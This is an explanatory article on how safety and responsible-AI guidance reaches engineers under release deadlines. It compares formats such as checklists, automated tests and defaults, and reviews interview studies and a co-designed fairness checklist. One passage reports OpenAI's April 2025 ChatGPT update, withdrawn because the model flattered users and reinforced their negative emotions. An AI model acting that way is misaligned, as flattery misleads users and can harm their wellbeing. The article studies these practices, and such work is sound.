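# Safety guidance engineers can use under tight deadlines

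## Safety guidance, its formats and how its effect is measured

Safety guidance is any instruction a company gives its engineers with the aim of making a system safer. Companies that develop AI products put this guidance in policies, checklists, training courses and the software their engineers use every day. Much of it falls under responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability in AI products. It is meant for practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build AI products, most of whom have release dates to meet.

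The format of safety guidance is the form in which it reaches an engineer. A rule about testing can be written in a policy document, listed on a checklist or enforced by a program that stops a release. The wording may be nearly the same in all three, but the formats place very different demands on an engineer who is short of time.

### The development cycle and its safety decisions

A team at a bank might maintain a machine-learning (ML) model, a program that has learned from past loans to recommend whether the bank should approve a new application. In each cycle of work, someone changes the training data, the model or, if the product runs on a large language model (LLM), the prompt (the written instructions the LLM receives). The team tests the new version, a colleague reviews the change, and the team releases it.

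Development cycles can be short. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 ML engineers whose organisations retrained models at intervals from an hour to a few months. The LLM application in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) went through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks, or about one every working day.

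Each stage involves a safety decision, though the people involved may not think of it as one. While preparing the data, an engineer may delete the columns that record applicants' age and sex, because the model should not use them. That is sensible, but the team would need those columns later to check the model's results by group. During testing, the team chooses what to measure, for whom, and which results count as failures.

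Reviewers then decide whether a bad result stops the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that some of the company's safety evaluations could block a launch, while it used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress. The last decision is how many users get the new version first and what would make the team withdraw it. Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed released changes to growing shares of users and approved each step by hand.

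Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that engineers added to the prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to keep its answers short. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps. The engineers tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations they ran and released it on 16 April 2026. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop, and they removed the line in the release of 20 April. The fault concerned quality more than safety, but the engineers missed it because of which evaluations they ran before release, a choice that every safety check involves.

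### One requirement in six formats

Suppose the bank wants its teams to *compare error rates across user groups before release*. An error rate is the share of cases the system gets wrong. The team tests its model on 10,000 past applications, 9,000 from people under 60 and 1,000 from people aged 60 or over. The current model has an error rate of 5% for younger applicants and 15% for older ones, or 6% overall. A new version has error rates of 4% and 20%. It looks like an improvement because its overall rate is 5.6%, but it makes more errors on older applicants.

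In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for a test that reports performance separately for different groups of people. They write that the idea is simple, but the designer's choices influence the result.

The table gives six versions of the requirement, with rough estimates of time for the bank's team.

| Format | The requirement in this format | Who must remember it | Time it costs | If nobody acts |
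|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy sentence**: a rule in a document that stands apart from the work | "Teams must compare error rates across user groups before release." | Every engineer, at the right moment | A minute to read, days to carry out | The release goes ahead |
| **Checklist item**: a line that someone ticks | "Have we compared error rates across user groups?" | Whoever fills in the checklist | Seconds to tick, hours or days to do | The box stays empty, and the release waits only if someone looks |
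| **Notebook prompt**: a message in the tool where data scientists write and run code | A panel with the error rate for each group, which appears when the model gets its score | Nobody, once the tool is in place | A minute or two to read | The panel stays unopened and the release goes ahead |
| **Automated test**: a program that passes or fails the new version | "Fail if any group's error rate is above 10%." | Whoever sets up the test, once | Hours or days to set up, then machine time | A failing version stays out of the product |
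| **Default setting**: what a tool does when the engineer chooses nothing | The testing tool splits results by age group unless someone switches this off | Whoever builds the tool | Almost none for the engineer | The comparison runs, though someone must still read it |
| **Reviewer's question**: a query from a person who examines the change | "What is the error rate for applicants over 60?" | The reviewer | Minutes to ask, hours to answer, plus the wait | The release goes ahead without the comparison |

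The policy sentence is short because it omits the steps needed to carry it out. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) lists those steps in nine requirements under a goal called "Quality of service". A team must identify the groups at risk, including those defined by two factors, such as older women, and check that its data covers them. It must choose metrics, set targets for the largest acceptable difference between groups and any minimum level, run the evaluation, and rework the design where a group falls short. It must also document factors that justify any remaining differences and publish information about those differences for customers.

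*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates the construct (the quality that matters, here equal treatment), the metric (the number that stands for it) and the criterion (the value that counts as good enough). In the bank's sentence, "error rates" could mean how often the model turns away good customers or how often it accepts bad risks, and comparing groups on these two rates can give opposite results. The sentence also gives no criterion, so a team that compares the groups, finds a gap of 16 percentage points and releases the model has complied with it.

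DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* comes with a small program that adds the list to a project's files. DrivenData mentions pressing deadlines as a reason for having a checklist, since people under pressure overlook things. Teams may delete items or mark them "N/A". Item D.2 covers fairness across groups and gives "tested for disparate error rates" as an example. Item A.4, earlier in the list, covers whether the team has collected data such as race or gender so that it can test for bias later. A team that first opens the checklist on the afternoon of the release may be unable to complete D.2 because it never collected the data described in A.4.

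The notebook prompt avoids part of that problem. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) describe an extension they built for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and see its results on the same page. When a data scientist scores a model, the extension calculates several error measures for each demographic group and shows an orange alert at the side of the screen. It keeps track of earlier versions of the data, so it can often calculate these measures even after someone has deleted the demographic column. Users can ignore the alert and carry on working.

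Automated warnings are similar to such prompts. They come from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it and reports likely faults. A linter makes the simplest checks of this kind. At the bank, a warning might appear beside the line of code that deletes the age column, though the engineer could still dismiss it.

An automated test can keep a failing model from being deployed unless someone intervenes. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a component that lets engineers specify measures, thresholds and "slices", which are subsets of the data such as one age group. The component compares a new model with an earlier one and marks the new model as "blessed" if it meets the criteria. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes a second component, which uses that mark to determine whether to deploy the model. If the model fails,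 an engineer in a hurry has to fix it or alter the test, and altering the test usually leaves a trace. The protection is weaker on the first run because there is no earlier model to compare against.

A default setting in the same tool works against the bank's requirement. If engineers name no slices, TensorFlow's component adds a single "overall" slice, and the bank's new model would pass, at 5.6% against 6%. The default in the table does the opposite. The difference matters because people tend to leave defaults alone. When Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning effort in Claude Code, most users kept the new setting even after the company added notices about how to change it.

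There are two main kinds of reviewer. A code reviewer is a colleague who examines a proposed change before it joins the shared code. An embedded reviewer is a safety, security or ethics specialist who works inside or beside a product team and comments on its decisions. Either can raise a problem that isn't on any list, such as applicants filling in the form in their second language. Review depends on the reviewer being present, attentive and able to delay a release.

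A seventh format, the instruction file, came with coding agents. It is a text file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads when it starts work. The bank could add the line "Run the group error report before proposing a change to the model." Engineers would then not have to remember the rule, though the agent may still fail to follow it. After the April incident, Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file so that changes meant for one model would apply only to that model.

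Every format except the default and the automated test requires a person to find time for the comparison in each cycle. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a workflow in which teams retest after every change to the prompt or model, but one practitioner in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) could run a formal evaluation only about once a month.

### Five outcomes that studies measure

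A claim that guidance "works" can mean any of five things: engineers saw the guidance, they consulted it (opened it and applied it to the task), they produced a document, they made a different decision, or harm fell. At the bank, less harm would mean that fewer creditworthy older people lost a loan because of the model's mistakes.

Success on one of these does not imply success on the next. The tool's log counts the orange alert as displayed when it appears on a data scientist's screen, even if the data scientist never clicks on it. Another data scientist clicks, reads that the error rate for older applicants is 20%, and closes the panel because the release is due in an hour. This person has consulted the guidance but produced nothing in response.

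A third team writes everything down. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* has a table in which a team names the groups that need attention, or enters "N/A" if the goal does not apply. Researchers can easily count completed tables, but a team can also fill one in by box-ticking, which means completing a required step without letting it affect the work. Sincere teams can also fail to improve their systems. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a "results-actionability gap", in which practitioners collect evaluation data but cannot turn it into improvements because they cannot tell which part of the system caused the failure. For example, the bank could not tell from its figure of 20% whether the fault lay in missing pension records or in the model.

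OpenAI's release of an updated ChatGPT model in April 2025 shows that a warning may not change a decision. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the model on 28 April, three days after completing the release, because it flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions.

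A changed decision may not reduce harm. Suppose the bank's team postpones its release and retrains the model until the error rate for older applicants drops from 20% to 17%. If the test had included only 100 older applicants, the 20% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Even a real improvement may not carry over to next year's applicants, who may differ from those in the test. A team can also narrow the gap between older and younger applicants without helping anyone, by making more mistakes about the younger ones.

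The five outcomes do not always occur in order. A default setting or an automated test can reduce harm even if most engineers have never read the rule behind it, so low readership is weak evidence that guidance failed.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, make a related distinction between usability and effectiveness. Usability is how easily people can use a tool, and effectiveness is the extent to which using it causes the desired outcome in a given setting. A study of whether the bank's engineers understand the panel would assess usability. To show effectiveness, a researcher would have to track what the team releases and what happens to applicants.

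### What each kind of study can establish

Interviews are a good way to learn why engineers act as they do. A researcher who asks the bank's engineers about their last release may learn that they wanted to compare the groups but had no age data, an obstacle that a count of completed forms would miss. But people forget, and they may make events sound more orderly to a stranger than they were. A few dozen interviews also cannot show how common a practice is or whether a particular format caused it. Surveys reach more people and can estimate how common a practice is, but they still rely on what respondents say about themselves.

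A before-and-after comparison can use records. For example, the bank might install the notebook prompt in March and find that the share of releases with a group comparison rose from 20% in the previous quarter to 50% in the next. Other changes around the same time could also explain the rise. A regulator may have written to the bank, or an embarrassing error may have led the bank both to install the prompt and to be more careful in general for a while.

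A comparison group helps here. If teams without the prompt went from 20% to 40% over the same months, the estimated effect falls from 30 percentage points to 10. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without the prompt.

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who receives the guidance, so any difference between the groups comes from the guidance or from luck, and they can calculate how much luck could explain. Harrison and colleagues randomly assigned 51 data scientists to three equal groups. One saw the tool's messages throughout a model-building task, another saw them only near the end, and the third never saw them. Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of timing, since both saw messages from the same tool.

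The weakness of such a design is its setting. The task was a two-hour online exercise with artificial loan data, with no manager waiting for a launch and no real applicant who could lose a loan. Berman and colleagues call success under such favourable conditions efficacy, and distinguish it from effectiveness in ordinary work. An experiment inside a company would be closer to ordinary work, but engineers without the prompt may pick up its advice from colleagues who have it. Assigning whole teams to use the prompt or go without it reduces this leakage but requires many more people, and the tool may change before the experiment ends. Such experiments are also rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

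Companies' accounts of their own failures are another source. The reports by Anthropic and OpenAI give dates, name the checks that the change passed and explain who decided what. Readers can learn from such reports how a safeguard failed once, but not how often it works, because companies seldom write about the releases in which it worked.

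## What practitioner studies report about deadlines

Most of what researchers know about how engineers treat safety guidance comes from asking engineers. Deng and colleagues brought this work together in an August 2026 review of 161 studies of responsible AI in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer science databases. They then searched broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, checking the first 300 results of each query, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed work and stopped collecting in August 2025.

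The number of studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Interviews were the most common method, and the interview studies had 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, but researchers watched practitioners at work and questioned them as they went in only three. Nearly all the evidence on deadlines therefore comes from what practitioners remember and choose to report. An engineer who skipped a test last month may misremember the schedule as tighter than it was, or may find it easier to blame the schedule than a lack of interest.

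The participants came mainly from the United States and Europe, and only nine of the papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of papers with US participants as about 80% in one passage and about 38% in another. Most studies were about predictive models like the bank's. Deng and colleagues call for research on generative AI and inside the companies that build the most advanced models, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes there may create different problems.

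### What changed after 2023

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) provides an early baseline, based on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. Marie Oldfield compared the survey answers with those from her own 2024 survey and found that a larger share of respondents saw fairness as an important concern. Part of the change could be because the two surveys reached different people in different ways. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They also described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

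Deng and colleagues report that practices changed along with attitudes. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had often did so after a public incident or because one colleague cared about it, and some found biases by accident. In studies published after 2023, more practitioners described established testing procedures at their companies. Some employers judged practitioners partly on documentation targets, and some had replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits.

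Some of this progress may reflect who took part in the studies. As companies created specialist RAI jobs, researchers had more specialists to interview, and specialists are more likely than ordinary engineers to know of a testing procedure and use it.

Other complaints have hardly changed since 2019. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers reported companies giving RAI work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number described practitioners who lacked the expertise for their RAI work, and more than 100 described guidance too abstract to apply to a real project. These counts show that the complaints are widespread among people who talk to researchers, but not how often teams drop safety tests, since a few participants' remarks could be enough for a paper to be counted.

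### How a shortage of time affects the work

The people developing the model or product feature usually set the dates and budget for RAI work, and the evaluation has to fit within them. Suppose the bank's team has ten working days for a release and plans to spend six on the model and four on the comparison between age groups. If the model takes nine days and the release date doesn't move, the comparison gets only one day because it comes last, even though nobody decided to shorten it.

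For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 specialists in machine-learning fairness from universities and companies. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in that study and in a 2024 study by Caitlin Lancaster and colleagues named unreasonable time limits as a key obstacle. These practitioners often made only superficial checks for bias when more time would have allowed a deeper analysis.

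A check can be superficial because it covers few groups. In the doctoral dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*, which makes the same argument at greater length, Smith (2025) quotes an expert whose team had a standard list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics. With unlimited time, the team might test every feature against all of them, but in practice it picked the few it expected to be most useful for the effort. Testing 15 characteristics takes 15 comparisons, plus another 105 if the team also examines every pair, such as age combined with sex. A team that skips some of these comparisons could easily miss a problem that affects only older women.

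It can also be superficial because it involves few people. Another of Smith's experts pointed out that a company can't try a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it ships, so user studies tend to be tiny. A third said results from small studies varied too much to support firm conclusions. The bank would need to test 400 older applicants instead of 100 to cut its margin of error from 8 percentage points to 4.

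Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies also had trouble keeping responsible AI documentation up to date while the model changed quickly. If a team releases a new version every working day and needs three days to document each one, its documentation will always describe a version it has already replaced. Participants worried that this kind of pressure turns documentation into box-ticking.

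Deng and colleagues report that leaders often push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. One expert in Smith's dissertation described colleagues who believed in fairness but had many other tasks, some of which they knew were more likely to earn them a promotion. Rewards therefore matter as well as deadlines, and if these colleagues were given an extra week, they might spend it on the tasks that help them get promoted.

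Startups are under more strain than large companies. Keeley Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses and startups recognised the value of checking their models for bias, but had little room to do it because of the pace of work and the need to keep the business alive. Large technology companies can at least assign the work to a dedicated team, though many studies found that such teams can be badly understaffed. In a company of ten people, the person who would run the fairness test is probably also the person finishing the product.

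### Ten teams and one kind of evaluation

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied the same kind of comparison that the bank's rule requires. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams' products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team, then invited the team to two 90-minute workshops. There, each team planned a disaggregated evaluation using steps that Barocas and colleagues had proposed, which meant deciding what good performance was, which groups were most at risk, and what data the test would need.

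Seven of the ten teams completed both workshops, which were held two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged participants to continue planning between sessions, but none of these teams discussed the topics again, though some had other fairness work under way. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about deadlines because it concerns a specific task over a known period. The participants had also volunteered, been paid, and had a researcher to guide them through the steps. Less willing teams with only a document on a company website are unlikely to do more.

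A product manager on a text-summarisation team said that the company wanted the product in many languages and places at once, that the team was "being asked to ship more faster", and that anything that slowed the expansion would cause tension. The manager had no budget for extra tests that required new data or labels. Managers also wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence.

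But time was only one of the obstacles. A team whose product identified skills in people's CVs had no approved way to collect demographic data because of the company's privacy rules, and an extra month before release would not have solved that. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues for data instead, which is quick but poorly suited to the purpose because, as one participant noted, the test would then cover people who type and talk like those building the system.

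Convenience also affected which groups teams chose to evaluate. Three of the seven workshop teams discussed prioritizing problems that would be easy to fix. One participant gave the example of British English, whose speakers, Madaio and colleagues comment, are unlikely to be among those the system serves worst. Other participants considered which failures might make headlines or matter to important customers. A team that follows these priorities can finish an evaluation on time without checking how well the system serves the people most at risk.

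Madaio and colleagues recruited through emails and message boards about AI fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than the average engineer. Six of the seven workshop teams built language products. The researchers call for studies of companies that require such evaluations, since a team that has to do them might behave differently from one that volunteered.

In all these studies, short schedules coincided with small budgets, missing data and managers who wanted growth. None of the researchers changed the deadline while keeping everything else the same. Their interviews make it plausible that time pressure reduces testing, but they can't show how much more testing an extra week would produce.

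### Consulting, ignoring and adapting guidance

Practitioners short of time sometimes consult guidance and benefit from it. In 2023, Nur Yildirim and colleagues studied how practitioners used Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical guide for product teams. Practitioners said it drew their attention to risks for customers that they had overlooked. Noticing a risk is useful, but it does not ensure that a team will change its product.

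Using guidance without understanding it can do damage. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. A model can often infer sex from other columns, so the bias may remain, and the team can no longer check for it without the deleted data. Both shortcuts are quick and make it seem that the team has dealt with bias.

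Participants in workshops run by Madaio and colleagues wanted their companies to supply a common list of demographic groups, which they thought would be easier to consult than a list each team had to invent. One suggested that a team should fail a requirement if it had not at least considered every group on the list. The same participant admitted that company-wide guidance on fairness is hard to write because so much depends on the product. A common list may save a team several meetings, but the team still has to decide which groups matter for its product, such as a fraud detector or a chatbot.

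Teams that ignore guidance seldom refuse it openly. The teams that did no further planning between workshops did other work instead, but they had not rejected the method. Three teams did decline the workshops after the first interview. A member of one, which worked on text prediction, said that someone who has to increase market share will see little reason to prioritize a disaggregated evaluation unless senior managers support and fund it. These people knew about the guidance, so sending it again would probably have changed little.

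Adapting guidance is harder to judge, because a sensible adjustment and a weakened test can look alike. For instance, some practitioners have rewritten items on fairness checklists to suit their own tools. Smith and colleagues describe their experts as "satisficing", or settling for a satisfactory result when the best one is out of reach. They trace this to competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win support from leaders. The table lists compromises from Smith's dissertation and what is lost with each one.

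| Ideal practice | What experts did instead | What the compromise loses |
|---|---|---|
| List all the harms a system might cause | Started with harms they already knew about | Unfamiliar harms |
| Ask affected users about their experience | Set up test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh | What such a user would actually notice |
| Compare results between demographic groups | Measured inequality across the whole system | Which group is worse off |
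| Find problems before release | Read complaints on social media and from customer service | The chance to prevent the harm |
| Set a minimum standard for fairness | Made the system as fair as a fixed limit on performance allowed | Any guarantee that the result is fair enough |

The inequality measure in the third row was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives an equal share and approaches 1 when one person receives everything. Applied to a music service, it could show that a few artists get most of the recommendations, but not whether those artists are mostly men. For a team with no demographic data, this is still better than no measurement, but it doesn't measure what the bank's rule covers.

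The last row describes a method that three of the experts had used. The team decides how much performance it is willing to lose and then picks the fairest model within that limit. Say the bank has three candidates:

- Model A has error rates of 4% for younger and 20% for older applicants, or 5.6% overall.
- Model B has rates of 4.5% and 16.5%, or 5.7% overall.
- Model C has rates of 6% and 11%, or 6.5% overall.

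If managers allow an overall error rate of up to 5.8%, the team chooses model B, which narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 12. Model C would narrow it to 5 points, but its error rate exceeds the limit. This method is quick and gives fairness some weight, but how much depends almost entirely on the limit, which the business side sets. The team may release B without anyone asking whether a 12-point gap is acceptable.

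Smith defends such compromises, arguing that modest progress is better than waiting for a perfect test that never happens. One expert added that a poor evaluation can always be replaced with a better one later. This is reasonable as long as someone returns to improve the evaluation. But the next release will have its own deadline, and the experience of Madaio and colleagues between workshops gives little reason to expect that unfinished fairness work resumes by itself. The interviews also include no measurements of how many harms the simpler tests caught, so the only support for these tests is the experts' judgement.

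### Awareness, authority and the idea of a gap

Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) argue in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* that more information does little to help if engineers already know about the risks. They base this on interviews with AI and software engineers in startups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. The engineers recognised possible harms and wanted to work responsibly, but could not turn their concerns into decisions, a condition the paper calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". One participant considered all the concerns valid but said that "none of them get raised".

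Vlasceanu and Collins identify five causes:

- Engineers who work on one layer of a system are far from the people who use it.
- Companies hand ethical questions over to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

Deadlines mostly belong in the same category as rewards for speed. The University of Manchester's press release *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) mentions safeguards that engineers wanted to build but felt unable to put into practice. It uses the term "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. According to Vlasceanu, raising a concern can also harm an engineer's career. An engineer facing that risk might keep quiet even when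 no release is due.

The researchers report that the pattern held for every participant, whatever their experience or type of employer. The press release does not give the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how much weight that agreement deserves. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings. Their claim that more ethics training will not fix the problem goes beyond what interviews can show. It is also in tension with the fifth cause on their list, because engineers who lack both training and authority may well need both.

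*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on skills. It found that companies were not applying ethical guidelines in everyday engineering, and recommended a strong ethical culture and people with both ethical and technical competence. The findings came from seven interviews and 51 survey responses, with participants recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and online forums. About half of the survey respondents worked in software development, and just over a quarter worked on both software and AI. Neither study is large or representative enough to show whether a company should spend more on training or on giving engineers the power to delay a release.

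Both assume that good principles exist and that something prevents engineers from applying them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question these assumptions in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including technology developers, researchers, police officers and staff of civil society organisations. Earlier research had focused on technology companies, where the profit motive can readily explain broken commitments. Almost everyone in the anti-trafficking field wants to reduce exploitation, but they still disagree about what responsible work requires.

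Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow an ethical concern through four stages. Someone has to perceive it, judge it important, find a way to act on it, and get the result built into the system or the rules around it. A concern can shrink or disappear at any stage. It is especially easy to lose at the first, because many ethical choices look purely technical. For example, a developer might treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking. The same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, so the choice of data may expose people who are not victims to surveillance. A developer who sees that choice as a question of data quality may never bring it to an ethics review.

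Fourteen interviews in one unusual field, five of them arranged through referrals from other participants, can't show how common this is among engineers who build commercial products. They do suggest that longer deadlines may not help when engineers haven't noticed a problem. At the bank, an engineer who knows the group comparison is missing could use an extra week to run it. A colleague who deleted the age column while tidying the data, without recognizing a problem, would probably spend the week improving the model.

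## The AI fairness checklist co-designed with practitioners

A checklist can suggest a test that an engineer would never have thought of, but it only helps if the engineer reads the right item while there is still time to act on it. By 2019, several organisations had published AI ethics checklists, mostly as yes-or-no questions, but few had involved the people who would fill them in. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, which they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020).

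The checklist's designers knew from aviation that having a checklist doesn't ensure people follow it. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots had skipped pre-flight checks that seemed redundant, or merged several into one, and missed critical actions as a result. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

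### How the researchers designed the checklist

The participants worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and advertising. Fifteen participants were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers recruited them mainly through mailing lists, social media and referrals, which probably favoured people who already cared about fairness.

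The work began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how teams found and dealt with unfairness in their systems. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist from earlier lists and research. The draft covered six stages, from the first idea for a system to its upkeep after release, with six to 14 items for each.

Two rounds of 90-minute workshops followed. In the first round, 19 people in eight workshops reviewed all the items, stuck notes beside those they wanted to change, and used coloured dots to mark the ones their team would find easy or hard. The researchers then revised the list and turned the participants' comments into storyboards (short comic strips) showing a team using a checklist well or badly. In the second round, 21 people commented on the new draft, reacted to the storyboards and drew their own.

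At least 17 of the 19 workshops in the second round had only one participant. The researchers therefore heard many individual opinions of the checklist but had few chances to see a whole team argue over an item, which is how they meant teams to use the checklist.

### How the items attach to existing meetings

The final version, the *AI Fairness Checklist*, has 25 numbered items, most of them divided into smaller steps. For each stage, it lists meetings where a team might work through that stage's items. The researchers had asked participants when their work already paused, and attached the items to those moments so that teams would not need extra meetings.

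| Stage | Suggested meetings | One task from the stage, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Envision** | Early planning and approval meetings | Describe the system's purpose and the people it will affect, and consider whether it should exist |
| **Define** | Spec reviews (what the system should do) and design reviews | Decide how to measure fairness and how far results may fall short |
| **Prototype** | Code reviews and go/no-go discussions | Test the prototype against those criteria, then try it with varied users even if it passes |
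| **Build** | Code reviews and ship reviews (whether to release) | Repeat the tests on the production version and update the documentation |
| **Launch** | The ship review before launch | Agree on how to decide when to withdraw the system |
| **Evolve** | Regular product reviews | Watch for unexpected groups of users and for results that no longer meet the criteria |

At the bank, the team might decide in a design review that error rates for younger and older applicants may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. When the prototype shows a 16-point gap, the team has failed a standard it set before seeing the result. Neither the bank's one-sentence policy nor the checklist contains such a standard. The checklist's designers left the numbers to each team, so a team that expects a large gap could set its limit at 20 points.

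If a system fails its criteria, the team is supposed to revise it. If it can't, it should document why, plan how to deal with the harm, and "consider aborting development". Similar wording recurs throughout the first four stages. It raises the option of stopping but doesn't give anyone the authority to stop. The bank's team could follow every instruction and still release the model after only briefly considering whether to stop.

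Madaio and colleagues deliberately kept the checklist loose. They modeled it on structural engineering, where a checklist can ensure that the right people have met and discussed risks nobody could list in advance. They thought fairness work was more like this kind of discussion than a fixed series of technical actions, and they warn in the checklist's introduction that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

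If four people at the bank spend 20 minutes discussing each of the 25 items, however, they use about 33 person-hours, or a tenth of their working time in a ten-day cycle, before anyone runs a test. Returning only to the 13 items in the last three stages would take about 17 person-hours. The list is easier to follow for a product that a team builds over a year than for a model it retrains every two weeks. The last item is to go back to earlier stages "at regular intervals", but the list doesn't specify how often.

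Participants also said some items would be especially hard to fit into their work. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods to consult the groups a system affects. Teams that tested for fairness before release often had no way to monitor it afterwards, although they did monitor revenue, speed and the number of users. The researchers kept both kinds of item, partly to push companies to change. The checklist includes consultation in each of its first four stages, which a team with two weeks until release is unlikely to manage.

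### What participants wanted and feared

As in other early studies, most teams had no procedure for fairness and dealt with problems as people happened to notice them. Many participants worried about missing harms they didn't know to look for, and several wanted a formal process because informal work was the first to be dropped when time ran short. One manager said that even in a room full of people who cared, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes".

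Participants wanted the process to fit their existing workflow and to come with examples. A software engineer praised privacy forms that had one or two rows already filled in, because the examples showed what an answer should look like. Participants also hoped that a checklist would start useful arguments in teams that otherwise never discussed fairness.

Practitioners doubted that much of this would happen without support from leaders. One data scientist recalled that ethics suddenly became a legitimate subject when a chief technology officer told staff to think about it. The data scientist could then write and circulate a list of questions, but could not make an organisation of a thousand people use it.

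The fears were partly about speed. The engineer who liked the privacy forms said "I get paid to go fast" and described competitors who released something every week. Participants also feared for their careers. A designer remembered senior employees urging a room of mostly junior designers to act ethically without worrying about their jobs, advice that is much easier to follow from a senior position. The data scientist who had written the list of questions felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to object.

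Others feared box-ticking. One participant remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly concluded that their software was secure. Another said that the way companies reward product managers encourages the managers to look as if they have done the right thing. Participants expected teams to game any item that required a particular number.

Some of these wishes conflict. One manager suggested a quarterly report showing a vice-president each product manager's fairness work marked green, yellow or red. That would get a leader's attention, but it would also give product managers a strong reason to make their work look green. The researchers tried to discourage superficial answers by using verbs such as "scrutinize" and "define" instead of yes-or-no questions. Such items are harder to tick off, but it is also harder to tell when a team has finished them.

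### How practitioners adapted the checklist

The introduction to the checklist encourages teams to add, change and remove items. To study what that involves, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, adapted the checklist to it while thinking aloud, and drew storyboards of how their team had adapted or would adapt the checklist.

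Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, and a fourth had used DrivenData's. The rest mostly described what they would do, so many of the findings are predictions by people who had not yet tried to fit the checklist into a real schedule.

Participants usually saw the work as the product manager's job, because product managers already handled legal and compliance requirements. The manager would need data scientists' help to work out which items applied. A few participants would also bring in outside experts, and one data scientist in healthcare wanted to hear from clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing.

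Some changes were simple, such as adding a rule about protected health information or leaving out a stage that didn't apply. Others altered the structure. One participant wanted to regroup the items from the six stages by theme, since related questions might come up at different times. A manager whose team used DrivenData's list reviewed it with colleagues at the start of each project, sometimes as one session of a half-day meeting.

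Several participants wanted to build the checklist into processes and software their teams already used. A policy specialist suggested attaching it to the privacy review to avoid "review fatigue" from too many approval steps. This would save a meeting, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could get lost among privacy concerns. The two can also conflict, as they did for the team in the 2022 workshops that had no demographic data because of its privacy rules. Adding the checklist to project-management software was difficult too, because such software generally suits tasks that a team finishes once, and many fairness items need repeating. Some companies' in-house tools also had no easy place for a checklist.

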